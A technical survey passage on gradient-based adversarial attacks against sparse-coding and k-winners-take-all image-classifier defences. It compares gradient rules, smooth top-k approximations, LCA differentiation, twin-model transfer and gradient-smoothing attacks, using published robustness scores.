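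## Gradients through coefficient selection and around the encoder

Top-T selection sets most of the coefficients in each patch to zero before the activation, so a surrogate derivative at the activation only helps with the coefficients that remain. The attacker also has to decide how gradients should pass through the selection step. The alternative is to skip the encoder and decoder altogether on the backward pass. This is too crude to work on the real defence, but the strongest attack on the 2020 version came from doing it on a related model.

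### The hidden runner-up

In the direct attack that Bakiskan and colleagues ran in 2020, gradients pass through the selected coefficients with derivative 1 and stop at all the others. They compare this to max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of a small group of values and passes the gradient back only to that one. This rule is the exact derivative of the selection step wherever no two coefficients tie at the cut-off, whereas the surrogate for the activation is an approximation. The rule is limited because it treats the current selection as fixed, while the attacker wants to change it.

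In this example, a patch has six coefficients and T = 3. All six atoms have an l1 norm of 5, so the threshold is 0.471 and the attacker can shift each coefficient by at most 0.157. The last three columns of the table show which coefficients the gradient passes through under each of three rules.

| Coefficient | Code | Can the attacker change the code? | Default | U = 4 | U = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
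| 0.90 | +5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −0.85 | −5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.52 | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.49 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |
| −0.05 | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |

The first two coefficients are too large to lose their places in the selection or fall below the threshold, and the last two are too small to reach it. Only the third and fourth matter, and they differ by only 0.03. The default rule gives the attacker a gradient for the third but not for the fourth.

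Suppose the loss would rise sharply if the fourth code switched on, but hardly depends on the third. Under the default rule, the attack uses its perturbation on the three selected coefficients and can bring in the fourth only by accident. With the top-U gradient and U = 4, the forward pass still keeps three coefficients, but the backward pass lets gradients through the four largest. This works because backpropagation computes the loss's sensitivity to every entry of the code, including those that are zero. If the fourth atom dominates the gradient, each PGD step of 1/255 raises its coefficient by about 0.02. After two steps the coefficient is 0.529 and exceeds the third, so the fourth code jumps from 0 to +5 and the third drops from +5 to 0.

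The top-U gradient is still a rough guide, because it treats the fourth code as an addition when it would replace the third. If the loss would rise with either code, the attack pushes both coefficients up, and the fourth may never overtake the third.

The activation comes after the selection, so it receives every unselected coefficient as 0. If the program evaluates the smooth surrogate derivative at that 0, with σ = 0.25, the fourth coefficient gets a weight of 1.8 instead of the 9.9 it would get at its true value of 0.49. With a much steeper surrogate, the weight at 0 would be almost zero and the top-U gradient would be useless. The attacker can avoid this by applying the activation to all the coefficients first and then setting the codes of those outside the top T to 0. The output is the same, since the activation treats each coefficient separately and maps 0 to 0, but every surrogate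 derivative now uses the coefficient's true value.

### When letting more gradient through helps

Bakiskan and colleagues tested the top-U gradient on the 2021 defence at ε = 8/255. They trained a separate decoder and classifier for each value of T, then attacked each model with the default rule and with U = 2T, using 10 and then 100 restarts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| T | Clean | Default, 10 restarts | U = 2T, 10 restarts | Default, 100 restarts | U = 2T, 100 restarts |
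|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.81 | 44.79 | 48.26 | 34.89 | 37.83 |
| 2 | 83.03 | 47.89 | 47.81 | 37.48 | 37.92 |
| 5 | 83.24 | 47.11 | 42.21 | 36.66 | 32.83 |
| 10 | 84.71 | 48.48 | 44.83 | 39.69 | 36.16 |
| 15 | 85.45 | 46.89 | 44.55 | 38.43 | 37.33 |
| 20 | 85.46 | 40.96 | 45.27 | 32.63 | 37.25 |

At T = 15, the setting the group chose for its published comparison, the top-U gradient lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points with 10 restarts and 1.1 points with 100. It helps the attack more at T = 5 and T = 10, but at T = 20 it raises robust accuracy by more than four points with either number of restarts.

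The threshold is a likely explanation. A runner-up changes the code only if it gets into the top T and exceeds its own threshold. When T is 5, the runners-up are the sixth to tenth largest coefficients, and many may be large enough to pass their thresholds. When T is 20, they rank 21st to 40th, and many are probably too small to pass even if the attacker gets them into the top T. The default rule then already covers most of the coefficients that matter, and the extra ones only add noise to the gradient. As this explanation predicts, the benefit of the top-U gradient shrinks steadily as T increases from 5, then turns negative.

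T = 1 needs a different explanation, since its only runner-up is the second-largest coefficient in the patch. Perhaps the gap between the two largest coefficients is often too wide for the attacker to close, so the second term in the gradient mostly misdirects the attack. Bakiskan and colleagues did not measure these gaps. They also trained only one model for each T, and the T = 20 model has an unusually low score under the default attack, so chance variation in training could explain some of the pattern.

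Larger values of U generally gave weaker attacks. The group tried U = 5T, U = 10T and the identity, which lets gradients through all 500 coefficients. With T = 15, up to 60 selected coefficients influence the gradient at one pixel value. U = 2T doubles this to 120 and U = 10T raises it to 600, but the attacker has no chance of getting most of the added coefficients selected.

A fixed U is therefore an imprecise way to choose which runners-up to include. The attacker could instead check each one against the perturbation limits. For two atoms with an l1 norm of 5, the gap to the weakest selected coefficient must be at most 0.314, and the runner-up's clean size must be at least 0.314 for it to reach the threshold. In the six-coefficient example, this test includes the fourth coefficient and excludes the last two. Nobody has reported results for such a rule on this defence, but the rule needs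 no extra passes through the network.

The choice of rule also affects which design looks best. With 100 restarts and the default rule, T = 20 has the lowest robust accuracy of the six models, nearly six points below T = 15. With the top-U gradient, T = 15 and T = 20 are practically equal. Anyone comparing front ends with different T should therefore run both rules on each and use the lower robust accuracy.

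### Smooth versions of top-k

The default rule ignores changes in the selection, and the top-U gradient ignores competition between coefficients for places. A smooth version of the selection step can account for both. It would also be relevant to k-winners-take-all, the activation that keeps the k largest outputs in every layer of a network. Xiao and colleagues defended that design partly on the grounds that they knew of no smooth approximation to it, and Tramèr and colleagues left finding one as an exercise for their readers.

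One way to construct an approximation is to write the selection as an optimisation problem. Let rᵢ be the size of coefficient i, or its signed value in a k-winners-take-all layer. The mask m, which is 1 for selected coefficients and 0 for the rest, solves

$$\max_{m}\;\sum_i m_i r_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le m_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i m_i=k .$$

The solution jumps when two coefficients trade places at the cut-off. Three standard modifications turn the jump into a gradual change.

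Adding random noise to the sizes and averaging the resulting masks makes mᵢ the probability that coefficient i is among the k largest. The average is smooth even though each individual mask is not. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial r_j}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_i(r+\sigma Z)\,Z_j\big],$$

where Z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The attacker can estimate this by running the ordinary selection many times, without differentiating it.

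A convex penalty achieves the same without randomness. Subtracting (μ/2)∑mᵢ² from the objective makes intermediate values attractive near the cut-off, and the solution becomes

$$m_i=\min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{r_i-t}{\mu},\,0\Big),\,1\Big),$$

with t chosen so that the entries add up to k. Coefficients far from the cut-off still get exactly 1 or 0.

The optimal transport version treats the coefficients as equal parcels to be delivered to two bins, "kept" and "dropped", where the first has room for k parcels. An entropy penalty allows parcels to be split between the bins, which gives

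$$m_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-t)/\mu}} .$$

In the six-coefficient example, noise with σ = 0.05 gives the third and fourth coefficients mask values of 0.66 and 0.34. The convex penalty with μ = 0.1 and the transport version with μ = 0.024 both give 0.65 and 0.35. All three leave the first two coefficients at practically 1 and the last two at practically 0. The choice between them depends mostly on how much computation each needs, and the width of the smoothing again matters more than its shape.

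Because the mask values must sum to k, their derivatives reflect the competition between coefficients for places. Under the convex penalty, raising the fourth coefficient by 0.01 raises its mask value by 0.05 and lowers the third's by the same amount. If the attacker applies the activation first, both coefficients have a code of +5. The mask then contributes 25(g₄ − g₃) to the gradient at the fourth coefficient, where g is the sensitivity of the loss to each code, whereas the top-U gradient uses only g₄. The mask's contribution is positive when these sensitivities predict that exchanging the third code for the fourth would raise the loss.

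As in BPDA generally, the attacker would use the smooth mask only on the backward pass and keep the real selection on the forward pass. Smooth approximations to the k-winners-take-all activation exist, but it is harder to say whether they produce a strong attack on a whole network. An exact forward pass removes the errors in the layers' outputs, but the errors in the derivatives still multiply from layer to layer, which was Xiao and colleagues' objection. A narrow mask gives nearly the same uninformative gradient as the real activation, while a wide one gives the wrong weights to thousands of units in every layer.

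*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reviews earlier attacks on k-winners-take-all. It lists transfer attacks, standard white-box attacks, PGD with more steps and a method that averages gradients, but no attack with a smooth top-k. Later work may have tried one. Tramèr and colleagues did not need a smooth top-k because their averaging method had already broken the defence.

They also suggest a different kind of stand-in, a network of the same type that keeps a larger share of its outputs. Its loss fluctuates less, so perturbations should be easier to find, and they might transfer to the sparser network. An earlier attack on a defence that randomly removed activations worked in a similar way. The original scores are somewhat encouraging. The strongest of the original attacks reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 3.9% for the network that kept 20% of its outputs and 13.1% for the one that kept 10%, both trained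 without adversarial training. The first network is therefore easier to attack directly, but these scores don't show whether its perturbations transfer.

### Gradients through an iterative solver

Front ends based on the locally competitive algorithm (LCA) have no separate selection step. The atoms compete over many small updates, and the code is whatever remains active at the end. For a patch x and a dictionary D, a program typically computes

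$$u^{(n+1)}=u^{(n)}+\eta\Big[D^{\top}x-u^{(n)}-(D^{\top}D-I)\,a^{(n)}\Big],\qquad a^{(n)}=S\big(u^{(n)}\big),$$

where u holds the atoms' internal states, S is the soft threshold and η is the step size. Every operation has a usable derivative, so the attacker needs no surrogate. There are two ways to obtain the gradient.

The first, unrolling, treats the updates as layers of a very deep network and backpropagates through all of them. Kasenbacher and colleagues describe it as widely used for training networks that contain an iterative algorithm. Unrolling gives the exact derivative of the program as it runs, including any early stopping. Its drawback is that the program has to store the state after every update, which takes about 135 MB of memory per image in single precision with 225 patches, 500 atoms and 300 updates.

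With η = 0.1, the decay term alone reduces the influence of an early state by a factor of almost 40,000 over a hundred updates. The patch x enters every update directly, which limits the protection this gives the defence, because the gradient from the last few updates reaches the image without crossing the whole chain. An attacker short of memory can unroll only those updates and will often get a reasonable approximation of the full gradient.

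The second way, implicit differentiation, ignores how the solver reached its answer and differentiates the conditions that the answer satisfies. Once the states have settled, let A be the set of active atoms, D_A the part of the dictionary that contains them, and λ the threshold. Their coefficients satisfy

$$D_A^{\top}D_A\,a_A=D_A^{\top}x-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(a_A),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial a_A}{\partial x}=\big(D_A^{\top}D_A\big)^{-1}D_A^{\top}.$$

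This requires solving one small system of equations per patch, however many updates the solver took. It assumes that the solver has converged, that the active set stays the same, and that no active atom is a linear combination of the others. If the deployed model stops after a fixed number of updates, well short of convergence, unrolling is the safer choice.

The formula also shows how competition between atoms can help an attacker. Suppose two active atoms have an inner product of 0.8. If a perturbation raises the patch's match with the first atom by 0.1 but leaves its match with the second unchanged, the first coefficient rises by 0.28 and the second falls by 0.22. The first coefficient responds to a pattern of length 1.67, while a plain inner product responds to an atom of length 1. A perturbation within the same limit can therefore change the coefficient roughly 1.7 times as much, if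 the pattern is spread over the pixels as evenly as the atom. The Santa Barbara encoder avoids this amplification because it takes inner products without competition.

Atoms outside the active set get no gradient under implicit differentiation, so the runner-up is hidden here as well. This matters more with a hard threshold, where an atom enters the code at full size, than with a soft one. Kasenbacher and colleagues give the general threshold function used in LCA,

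$$T(u)=\frac{u-\alpha\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma(u-\lambda)}},$$

which approaches a jump at λ as γ grows (in the hard-threshold case, with α = 0). An attacker facing a hard threshold could keep the real function on the forward pass and use a smaller γ for the derivative, much like choosing a wider surrogate for the ternary activation.

For years, papers on LCA defences did not test this kind of attack. In *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) attacked ordinary classifiers by changing one or three pixels, using a gradient-free search. They then passed the altered images through LCA and classified the reconstructions, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the LCA front end. On a ResNet, the three-pixel attack left 27.6% accuracy. LCA reconstruction raised this by up to 45.2 points, and a Gaussian blur raised it by up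 to 51.3. They left out gradient attacks because these often distorted the small CIFAR-10 images beyond recognition.

In *LCANets*, Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) claim to have run the first attacks with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer. Their image and video classifiers had an LCA layer at the front, which passed its code to the rest of the network without reconstructing the input. The classifiers performed well under noise and other ordinary corruptions, and were competitive under a black-box attack. They were not robust to white-box PGD on a video dataset, which contradicted earlier hypotheses about sparse coding. In the accompanying talk, Teti noted that attacks on previous sparse coding defences had used little or no knowledge of the layer.

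Dibbo and colleagues applied this design to speech in 2023, training models to tell three spoken words apart. PGD broke their single-layer model almost completely, which fits the 2022 result. They also replaced both convolution layers of a small network with LCA layers, and that model's scores follow an odd pattern. FGSM is an attack that takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient.

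| Perturbation limit | One LCA layer, FGSM | One LCA layer, PGD | Two LCA layers, FGSM | Two LCA layers, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.1% | 2.8% | 67.9% | 58.8% |
| 0.016 | 12.3% | 0.5% | 41.8% | 58.5% |
| 0.02 | 9.2% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 57.9% |
| 0.03 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 41.4% | 56.7% |

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM because it takes many steps and can correct its direction between them. It does with one LCA layer, but with two it does less damage than FGSM at perturbation limits of 0.016 and above, and raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers accuracy under PGD by only two points. This looks like gradient masking. Dibbo and colleagues interpret the scores as robustness and do not state how their gradients passed through the solver, so it is unclear whether the unrolled updates or the attack settings are at fault. An easy way to find out would be to compare an unrolled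 gradient with an implicit one on the same model.

### Treating the whole autoencoder as the identity

All of these methods propagate the gradient into the encoder. For the 2020 defence, Bakiskan and colleagues also tried bypassing the encoder. The decoder's output has the same shape as the input image, so the attacker can take the classifier's gradient with respect to that output and apply it directly to the input, as Athalye and colleagues did with JPEG compression. This treats the encoder and decoder together as the identity on the backward pass.

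On the real defence, the identity attack leaves 79.48% accuracy, compared with 80.06% on clean images. Joint training never required the decoder to reproduce the picture, so a value in its output need not depend on the corresponding input pixel. The gradient then has about as many wrong signs as right ones, and the attack does little more than add noise. Three variants of the defence, each without one of the encoder's steps, give similar results, and in all three the identity attack is weaker than the one that goes through the encoder.

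The group also trained a second version of the defence, with the same encoder but a decoder that has to reproduce the image. This decoder trains for 50 epochs to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean input, and the classifier then trains on the decoder's outputs. The two versions have almost identical clean accuracy, but the attacks rank in the opposite order on the second.

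| Decoder | Clean | Gradient through the encoder | Identity for the whole autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained jointly with the classifier | 80.06% | 61.28% | 79.48% |
| Trained to reconstruct the image | 80.03% | 65.83% | 30.01% |

The reconstructions are close enough to the inputs for the identity to be a sensible approximation. They look slightly out of focus, and the group found that a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.625 pixels matches them best. With a blur this narrow, a change to one pixel stays mostly at that pixel.

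More surprisingly, the identity beats the gradient through the encoder by more than 35 points, although it uses far less knowledge of the defence. A likely reason is that the gradient through the encoder misses the runner-up, along with every other coefficient that was not selected. In the 2020 encoder, an average of only 2.5 of the 500 coefficients per patch survive the random dropout, and the gradient passes only through those. Averaging over 40 random draws brings in more of the 50 selected coefficients, but never the other 450. With the identity, the attack adds to the image whatever change the classifier is sensitive to, regardless of which coefficients are selected, and if this change is strong enough, the encoder will select new coefficients to represent it.

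Random dropout gave the reconstructing version some protection. Without it, and with a single coefficient per patch, robust accuracy under the strongest attack was 19.64% instead of 30.01%. The same change made hardly any difference to the jointly trained version.

### Transfer from a reconstructing twin

The identity attack fails on the real defence but works on the reconstructing version, which has the same encoder. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on the reconstructing version and applied them to the real defence.

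1. Copy the defence's dictionary and encoder.
2. Train a new decoder to reproduce clean images from the sparse code.
3. Train a new classifier on the reconstructed images.
4. Run PGD on this twin, treating its encoder and decoder as the identity on the backward pass.
5. Apply the finished perturbation to the real defence.

The group trained a decoder and a classifier in 2.7 hours on one graphics card, less than the 3.5 hours a standard attack took. The transferred perturbations reduced the real defence's accuracy to 39.53%, compared with 61.28% under the best direct attack. Running 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 38.93%, and adding random draws or restarts had even less effect.

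The 39.53% is the best result from several source models. The group built four twins, one with the complete encoder and three that each lacked one step, attacked each twin both through the encoder and with the identity, and reported the attack that did the most damage. This was the identity attack on the twin without the ternary activation, although the real defence has that activation and the identity attack never differentiates it. Exact coefficients carry more information about the image than ternary ones, so this twin's decoder can probably reconstruct the image more faithfully, which makes the identity a better approximation.

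The source model has to resemble the target in the right way. For comparison, the group transferred perturbations from an adversarially trained classifier with no sparse coding front end, and the target kept 57.76% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks can be strong if the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack. The twin's decoder and classifier are quite different from the real ones, but it selects the same coefficients from any given image, apart from the random dropout. That similarity seems to be what matters, since everything the real classifier receives has to pass through this selection.

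The group's own explanation is similar. They argue that an attack on this defence succeeds only to the extent that it changes which coefficients the encoder selects. The encoder preserves information about the original image, so a decoder that reproduces the image may give the attacker better guidance on how to change the selection than one whose output is unrecognisable.

To support this, they estimated how many patches each attack corrupts. For every patch, they counted the coefficients that the attack had brought into the top 50. Each of these disappears in the random dropout with probability p = 0.95, so a patch with j new coefficients escapes corruption with probability 0.95ʲ. If qᵢ(j) is the share of patches in image i that have j new coefficients, the expected share of corrupted patches is

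$$z_i=1-\sum_{j=0}^{T}q_i(j)\,p^{\,j}.$$

A patch has a 5% chance of corruption with one new coefficient and a 40% chance with ten. Across the test images, the attack from the twin corrupted a larger share of patches than the direct attack did.

This fits the explanation but does not confirm it. Any attack that uses its perturbation more effectively would probably corrupt more patches, whatever the reason for its success. The estimate also leaves out the ternary activation, so it counts new coefficients that fall below the threshold and never reach the decoder. It misses the damage from removing coefficients from the selection, which the group acknowledges, and from pushing selected ones across the threshold. Changing the selection is therefore probably not the only way for an attack to succeed, although the group's wording suggests that it is.

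When they removed top-T selection from the real defence and retrained it, the direct attack reduced accuracy to 23.35%, against 29.95% for the best transfer attack. The direct attack recovered without selection to block its gradients, but it also matched the transfer attack when they removed only the ternary activation. The combination of the two steps seems to weaken the direct attack, which would make sense if the attack evaluates the surrogate derivative only at the few coefficients that the selection keeps.

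The attack from the twin was also the strongest on Imagenette, where the group used larger patches and 1,000 atoms. It lowered accuracy from 79.36% to 65.45% at a limit of 8/255, a much smaller drop than on CIFAR-10. The defence may be more robust on larger images, or the twin may have been a worse substitute for the defence there. The published scores are not enough to tell which.

Building a twin is easy for this defence because its encoder is fixed and separate from everything that follows, so an attacker can attach a new decoder to it. Bakiskan and colleagues warn that similar transfer attacks may be harder to design for other architectures. Their 2021 paper includes transfer attacks from many source models in its tests of the newer defence, but gives no score for a reconstructing twin.

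## Gradient smoothing: averaging over nearby inputs

The attacks described so far compute the gradient at a single input. If the loss jumps up and down between neighbouring inputs, that gradient predicts poorly what the loss will be one step away. Gradient smoothing instead averages the gradient over many nearby inputs. This method defeated k-winners-take-all, the activation that keeps only the k largest outputs of every layer, but it hardly changed the score of the 2021 sparse coding defence. The two experiments used very different distances and numbers of inputs, so the second result is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks.

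### What the attacker averages

Let L(x) be the loss at image x, and let Z be a list of independent standard normal numbers, one per pixel value. Adding σZ to the image gives a noisy copy, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker can compute the gradient at M noisy copies and take the mean:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla L(x+\sigma Z_i).$$

This is gradient averaging. The attacker can also run the model on the noisy copies without computing any gradients, and combine the losses:

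$$\frac{1}{\sigma M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} Z_i\,L(x+\sigma Z_i).$$

This loss-value estimate weights each noise pattern by the loss it produced, so patterns that raise the loss get more weight. Both methods smooth the gradient, but they can give different estimates when the loss has jumps.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks similar on paper. If r stands for the random numbers that a model draws when it runs, EOT computes

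$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla L_{r_i}(x).$$

EOT averages M gradients, all taken at the same input. On a model without randomness, such as the 2021 front end, these gradients are identical, so EOT does the same as plain PGD but takes M times the computation.

Software libraries use the name EOT inconsistently. The EOT attack in adversarial-attacks-pytorch has a setting for the "number of models" over which it averages the gradient, which matches the definition above. The SecML-Torch tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* uses EOT to mean an average over nearby inputs. A robustness score labelled "PGD with EOT" may therefore come from either kind of averaging.

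### The slope of an averaged loss

The loss-value estimate works because adding noise turns a function with jumps into a smooth one. Let p be the density of the noise σZ. The averaged loss is

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\sigma Z)\big]=\int L(u)\,p(u-x)\,du .$$

In the integral, x appears only inside the density, which is smooth. One can therefore differentiate the density and leave L alone, even if L has no useful derivative. For a normal density, the gradient of p(u − x) with respect to x is p(u − x) times (u − x)/σ². Writing u as x + σZ again gives

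$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,L(x+\sigma Z)\big].$$

The gradient of the averaged loss is the mean of the product of the noise and the loss, divided by σ. The same identity gave the derivative of the noisy top-k mask.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, considered this identity for attacks on classifiers that average their predictions over noisy copies of the input. Their version includes a middle expression, the mean of the true gradients, which they set equal to the mean of noise times output. They say the derivation also covers classifiers that return only a label. This holds for the mean of noise times output, but the mean of the true gradients is then zero, because a label has zero gradient almost everywhere.

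The atom with an l1 norm of 5 shows the difference between averaging gradients and averaging codes. Its code jumps from 0 to +5 when its coefficient reaches 0.471. Suppose the coefficient is 0.50 and the attacker adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.05. The code is flat at every noisy value, so averaging gradients returns zero however many values the attacker tries. The average code is 5 times the probability that the noisy coefficient exceeds the threshold, so it is 3.61 at a coefficient of 0.50 and 2.08 at 0.46. Its slope at 0.50 is about 34.

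The loss-value estimate recovers this slope from outputs alone. Noise of +0.05 and −0.05 moves the coefficient to 0.55 and 0.45, where the codes are +5 and 0 respectively, so this pair contributes to the estimate. Noise of +0.01 and −0.01 leaves the code at +5 in both cases, so the two contributions cancel. Averaging over all draws gives an estimate of 34.

Most functions that matter here lie between a flat step and a smooth curve. Take a function f of one coefficient, with jumps of size Δ_k at points t_k, and noise η with density p, symmetric around zero. Then

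$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(c+\eta)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f'(c+\eta)\big]+\sum_k \Delta_k\,p(t_k-c).$$

Gradient averaging estimates only the first term. That term is the whole slope for the soft threshold, which has no jumps, and zero for the ternary activation. A hard threshold has both terms. With the same noise and a coefficient of 0.50, its average gradient is 0.72, while the slope of its average output is 3.9. A k-winners-take-all network also has sloping pieces separated by jumps, so gradient averaging gives the attacker a direction, but that direction omits the effect of the jumps.

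### The surrogate derivative as an average

A surrogate derivative supplies the missing jump term at one layer. Its connection with noise is exact for the smooth staircase that Bakiskan and colleagues built from two tanh curves in 2020. Suppose that η has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with slightly heavier tails than the normal. With scale s, the probability that η is below u is

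$$F(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u/s}}=\frac12\Big[1+\tanh\frac{u}{2s}\Big].$$

With noise added to the coefficient c, the ternary activation outputs +‖d‖₁ with probability F(c − θ), because the noise must lift the coefficient to the threshold θ. It outputs −‖d‖₁ with probability 1 − F(c + θ). The average output is therefore

$$\|d\|_1\big[F(c-\theta)+F(c+\theta)-1\big]=\frac{\|d\|_1}{2}\Big[\tanh\frac{c-\theta}{2s}+\tanh\frac{c+\theta}{2s}\Big].$$

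This is the 2020 staircase with a width of 2s. The attack used a width of 0.25, which corresponds to s = 0.125, or noise with a standard deviation of 0.227.

Other kinds of noise give other surrogates. For any symmetric density p, the derivative of the averaged activation is ‖d‖₁[p(c − θ) + p(c + θ)]. Normal noise gives two bell curves, centred at c = θ and c = −θ. Uniform noise between −0.157 and 0.157, which is how far the attacker can shift this atom's coefficient, gives a constant derivative for coefficient sizes between 0.314 and 0.627 and zero elsewhere. On a clean image, the attacker can switch the code in exactly that range.

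The match holds for one coefficient and would extend to the whole model only if everything after the code were linear. The decoder and classifier are not linear, so their average output over many noisy codes differs from their output at the average code. The attack also measures the sensitivity of the loss at the one real code, not at the average code.

Suppose that two atoms, each with an l1 norm of 5, both have coefficients of 0.45 and codes of 0, and that the loss depends on their codes s₁ and s₂ through s₁s₂/25. Switching on both codes raises the loss by 1, but switching on only one leaves it unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to each code is therefore zero when both codes are 0, so every surrogate derivative gives a zero gradient. If independent logistic noise with scale 0.125 is added to the two coefficients, each code switches on with a probability of about 0.46, and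 the average loss rises at a rate of about 0.9 with either coefficient. An attack that averages over noisy inputs can thus find combinations of changes that it could not find with any surrogate at a single input.

Real noise also enters through the pixels. A patch has 48 pixel values and 500 coefficients, so pixel noise cannot shift all the coefficients independently. It can also change which coefficients the encoder selects. The surrogate leaves out both effects.

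### How many samples the estimate needs

Backpropagation gives the derivatives for all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Each loss value is a single number, so the attacker needs many of them to estimate how each pixel affects the loss. The resulting estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the averaged loss but has high variance.

Much of this variance is easy to remove. If the loss at the image is 2, every noise pattern enters the sum with a weight of about 2, whether or not it did any damage. The usual remedy is to use each noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, and multiply it by the difference between the two losses:

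$$\frac{1}{\sigma M}\sum_{i=1}^{M/2} Z_i\big[L(x+\sigma Z_i)-L(x-\sigma Z_i)\big].$$

Pairing cancels the constant part of the loss. Suppose that the loss is linear over the distances involved, that every pixel value matters equally, and that the best perturbation of 8/255 raises the loss from 2 to 7. With σ = 8/255 and 20,000 loss values, the paired estimate has the right sign at about 96% of pixel values, compared with about 55% without pairing.

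Smaller samples give much weaker estimates. With 300 loss values in pairs, about 59% of the signs are right, which gives one PGD step 17% of its greatest possible effect. With 40 loss values, 53% of the signs are right, and the effect falls to 6%. The errors differ from step to step, so an attack with many steps can still make progress.

Gradient averaging doesn't have this problem. If the loss is linear, one gradient is exact; otherwise, a modest number of samples is enough to average out local fluctuations. But more samples don't correct the bias of gradient averaging, because the gradients at the sampled points don't include the effect of jumps in the loss.

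Salman and colleagues compared both types of estimator on classifiers that average over noise as a defence. The underlying networks were ordinary and had usable gradients. The loss-value attack, which the paper prints without pairing, was quite weak, and they suspected that its variance was too high. Their strongest attack differentiated through the mean prediction over up to 128 noisy copies, and more copies added little. That estimator is also biased, because it takes the logarithm of an average over a finite number of copies, but the bias shrinks as the number grows.

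They also warn against confusing the loss of the average prediction with the average of the losses. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. The average loss is 3.5, almost all of it from the second copy, while the loss of the average probability is 0.8. An attack on a classifier that averages its own predictions should use the loss of the average, because the classifier fails when that average is wrong. A model with a non-random sparse coding front end runs once, on one image, so both averages only help to find a direction in which to change the image.

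### The defeat of k-winners-take-all

Xiao and colleagues had argued that no smooth approximation would work on a whole k-winners-take-all network. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated an average gradient over nearby inputs, without approximating any layer. At every PGD step, they computed this estimate from 20,000 random perturbations, drawn in pairs of opposite sign with a standard deviation of 8/255. They ran the attack for 100 steps on networks that keep 10% of their outputs, and limited the adversarial perturbation to 8/255.

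The attack cut the normally trained network's accuracy from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%. An ordinary ReLU network with adversarial training had kept 43.6% accuracy in the original tests, so adding the new activation made the defence far worse. As with thermometer encoding, this is probably because the network had trained against a weak attack.

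The radius was large compared with the fluctuations. In the plot of the gap between class scores, a perturbation of 0.1% of the pixel range covered several plateaus and jumps. The noise had a standard deviation about thirty times that size, so the 20,000 points were spread over many plateaus, and the average reflected the overall trend of the loss.

The paper is ambiguous about what the attack averaged. Its text proposes a black-box attack that queries the model and estimates gradients from finite differences, which would use paired loss values. The printed formula instead adds the gradients of the loss at x + δ and x − δ, where δ is the noise. It also divides by σ, which belongs in the finite-difference estimate but not in a mean of gradients, and this suggests a misprint. Dividing by σ would not affect the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

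SecML-Torch's adaptation of the attack supports this reading. The tutorial describes an attack that queries the model without computing its gradient. The code, in *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.modular_attacks.eot_gradient*, multiplies each noise pattern by the difference between two losses and never backpropagates through the model. This evidence is indirect, because an adaptation can differ from the original. Tramèr and colleagues released their own code, which is a better guide than the formula for anyone repeating the experiment.

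If the attack used loss values, its success could depend largely on the jumps between plateaus, which gradient averaging leaves out. If it averaged gradients, the slopes on the plateaus alone were enough to break the defence. Either way, the attack required a great deal of computation, evaluating the model two million times per image (20,000 points at each of 100 steps).

The SecML-Torch tutorial uses fewer points, 300 per step, and a standard deviation of 0.03. Its example covers only five images, so the scores illustrate the method but don't measure robustness. An ordinary PGD attack that returns its last perturbation succeeded on none of them. A version that returns the best perturbation it found succeeded on two, and the smoothed attack succeeded on four. Ordinary PGD had therefore found working perturbations for two images but not returned them, a problem that is more likely to matter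 when the loss fluctuates.

### The Weierstrass transform attack

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) uses a form of smoothing that takes much less computation. It smooths the loss with the Weierstrass transform, which averages a function over normal noise added to its input, so the result is the L_σ defined above. At each step, the attack draws 16 noisy copies of the current image, computes the ordinary gradient at each, and moves along the sign of the mean gradient.

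They tested six defences whose loss surfaces looked rugged in plots. The results for k-winners-take-all, at a limit of 8/255, were as follows.

| Dataset and network | Steps | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under smoothed PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 58.0% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 | 48.2% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10 | 44.3% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 100 | 37.5% | 15.3% |
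| Imagenette, wide ResNet | 10 | 55.7% | 33.6% |
| Imagenette, wide ResNet | 100 | 52.0% | 28.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from extra computation, because each smoothed step uses 16 gradients. But on CIFAR-10, computing gradients at neighbouring points was clearly more effective than taking more steps. Ten smoothed steps (160 gradients per image) did 15 points more damage than a hundred plain steps (100 gradients).

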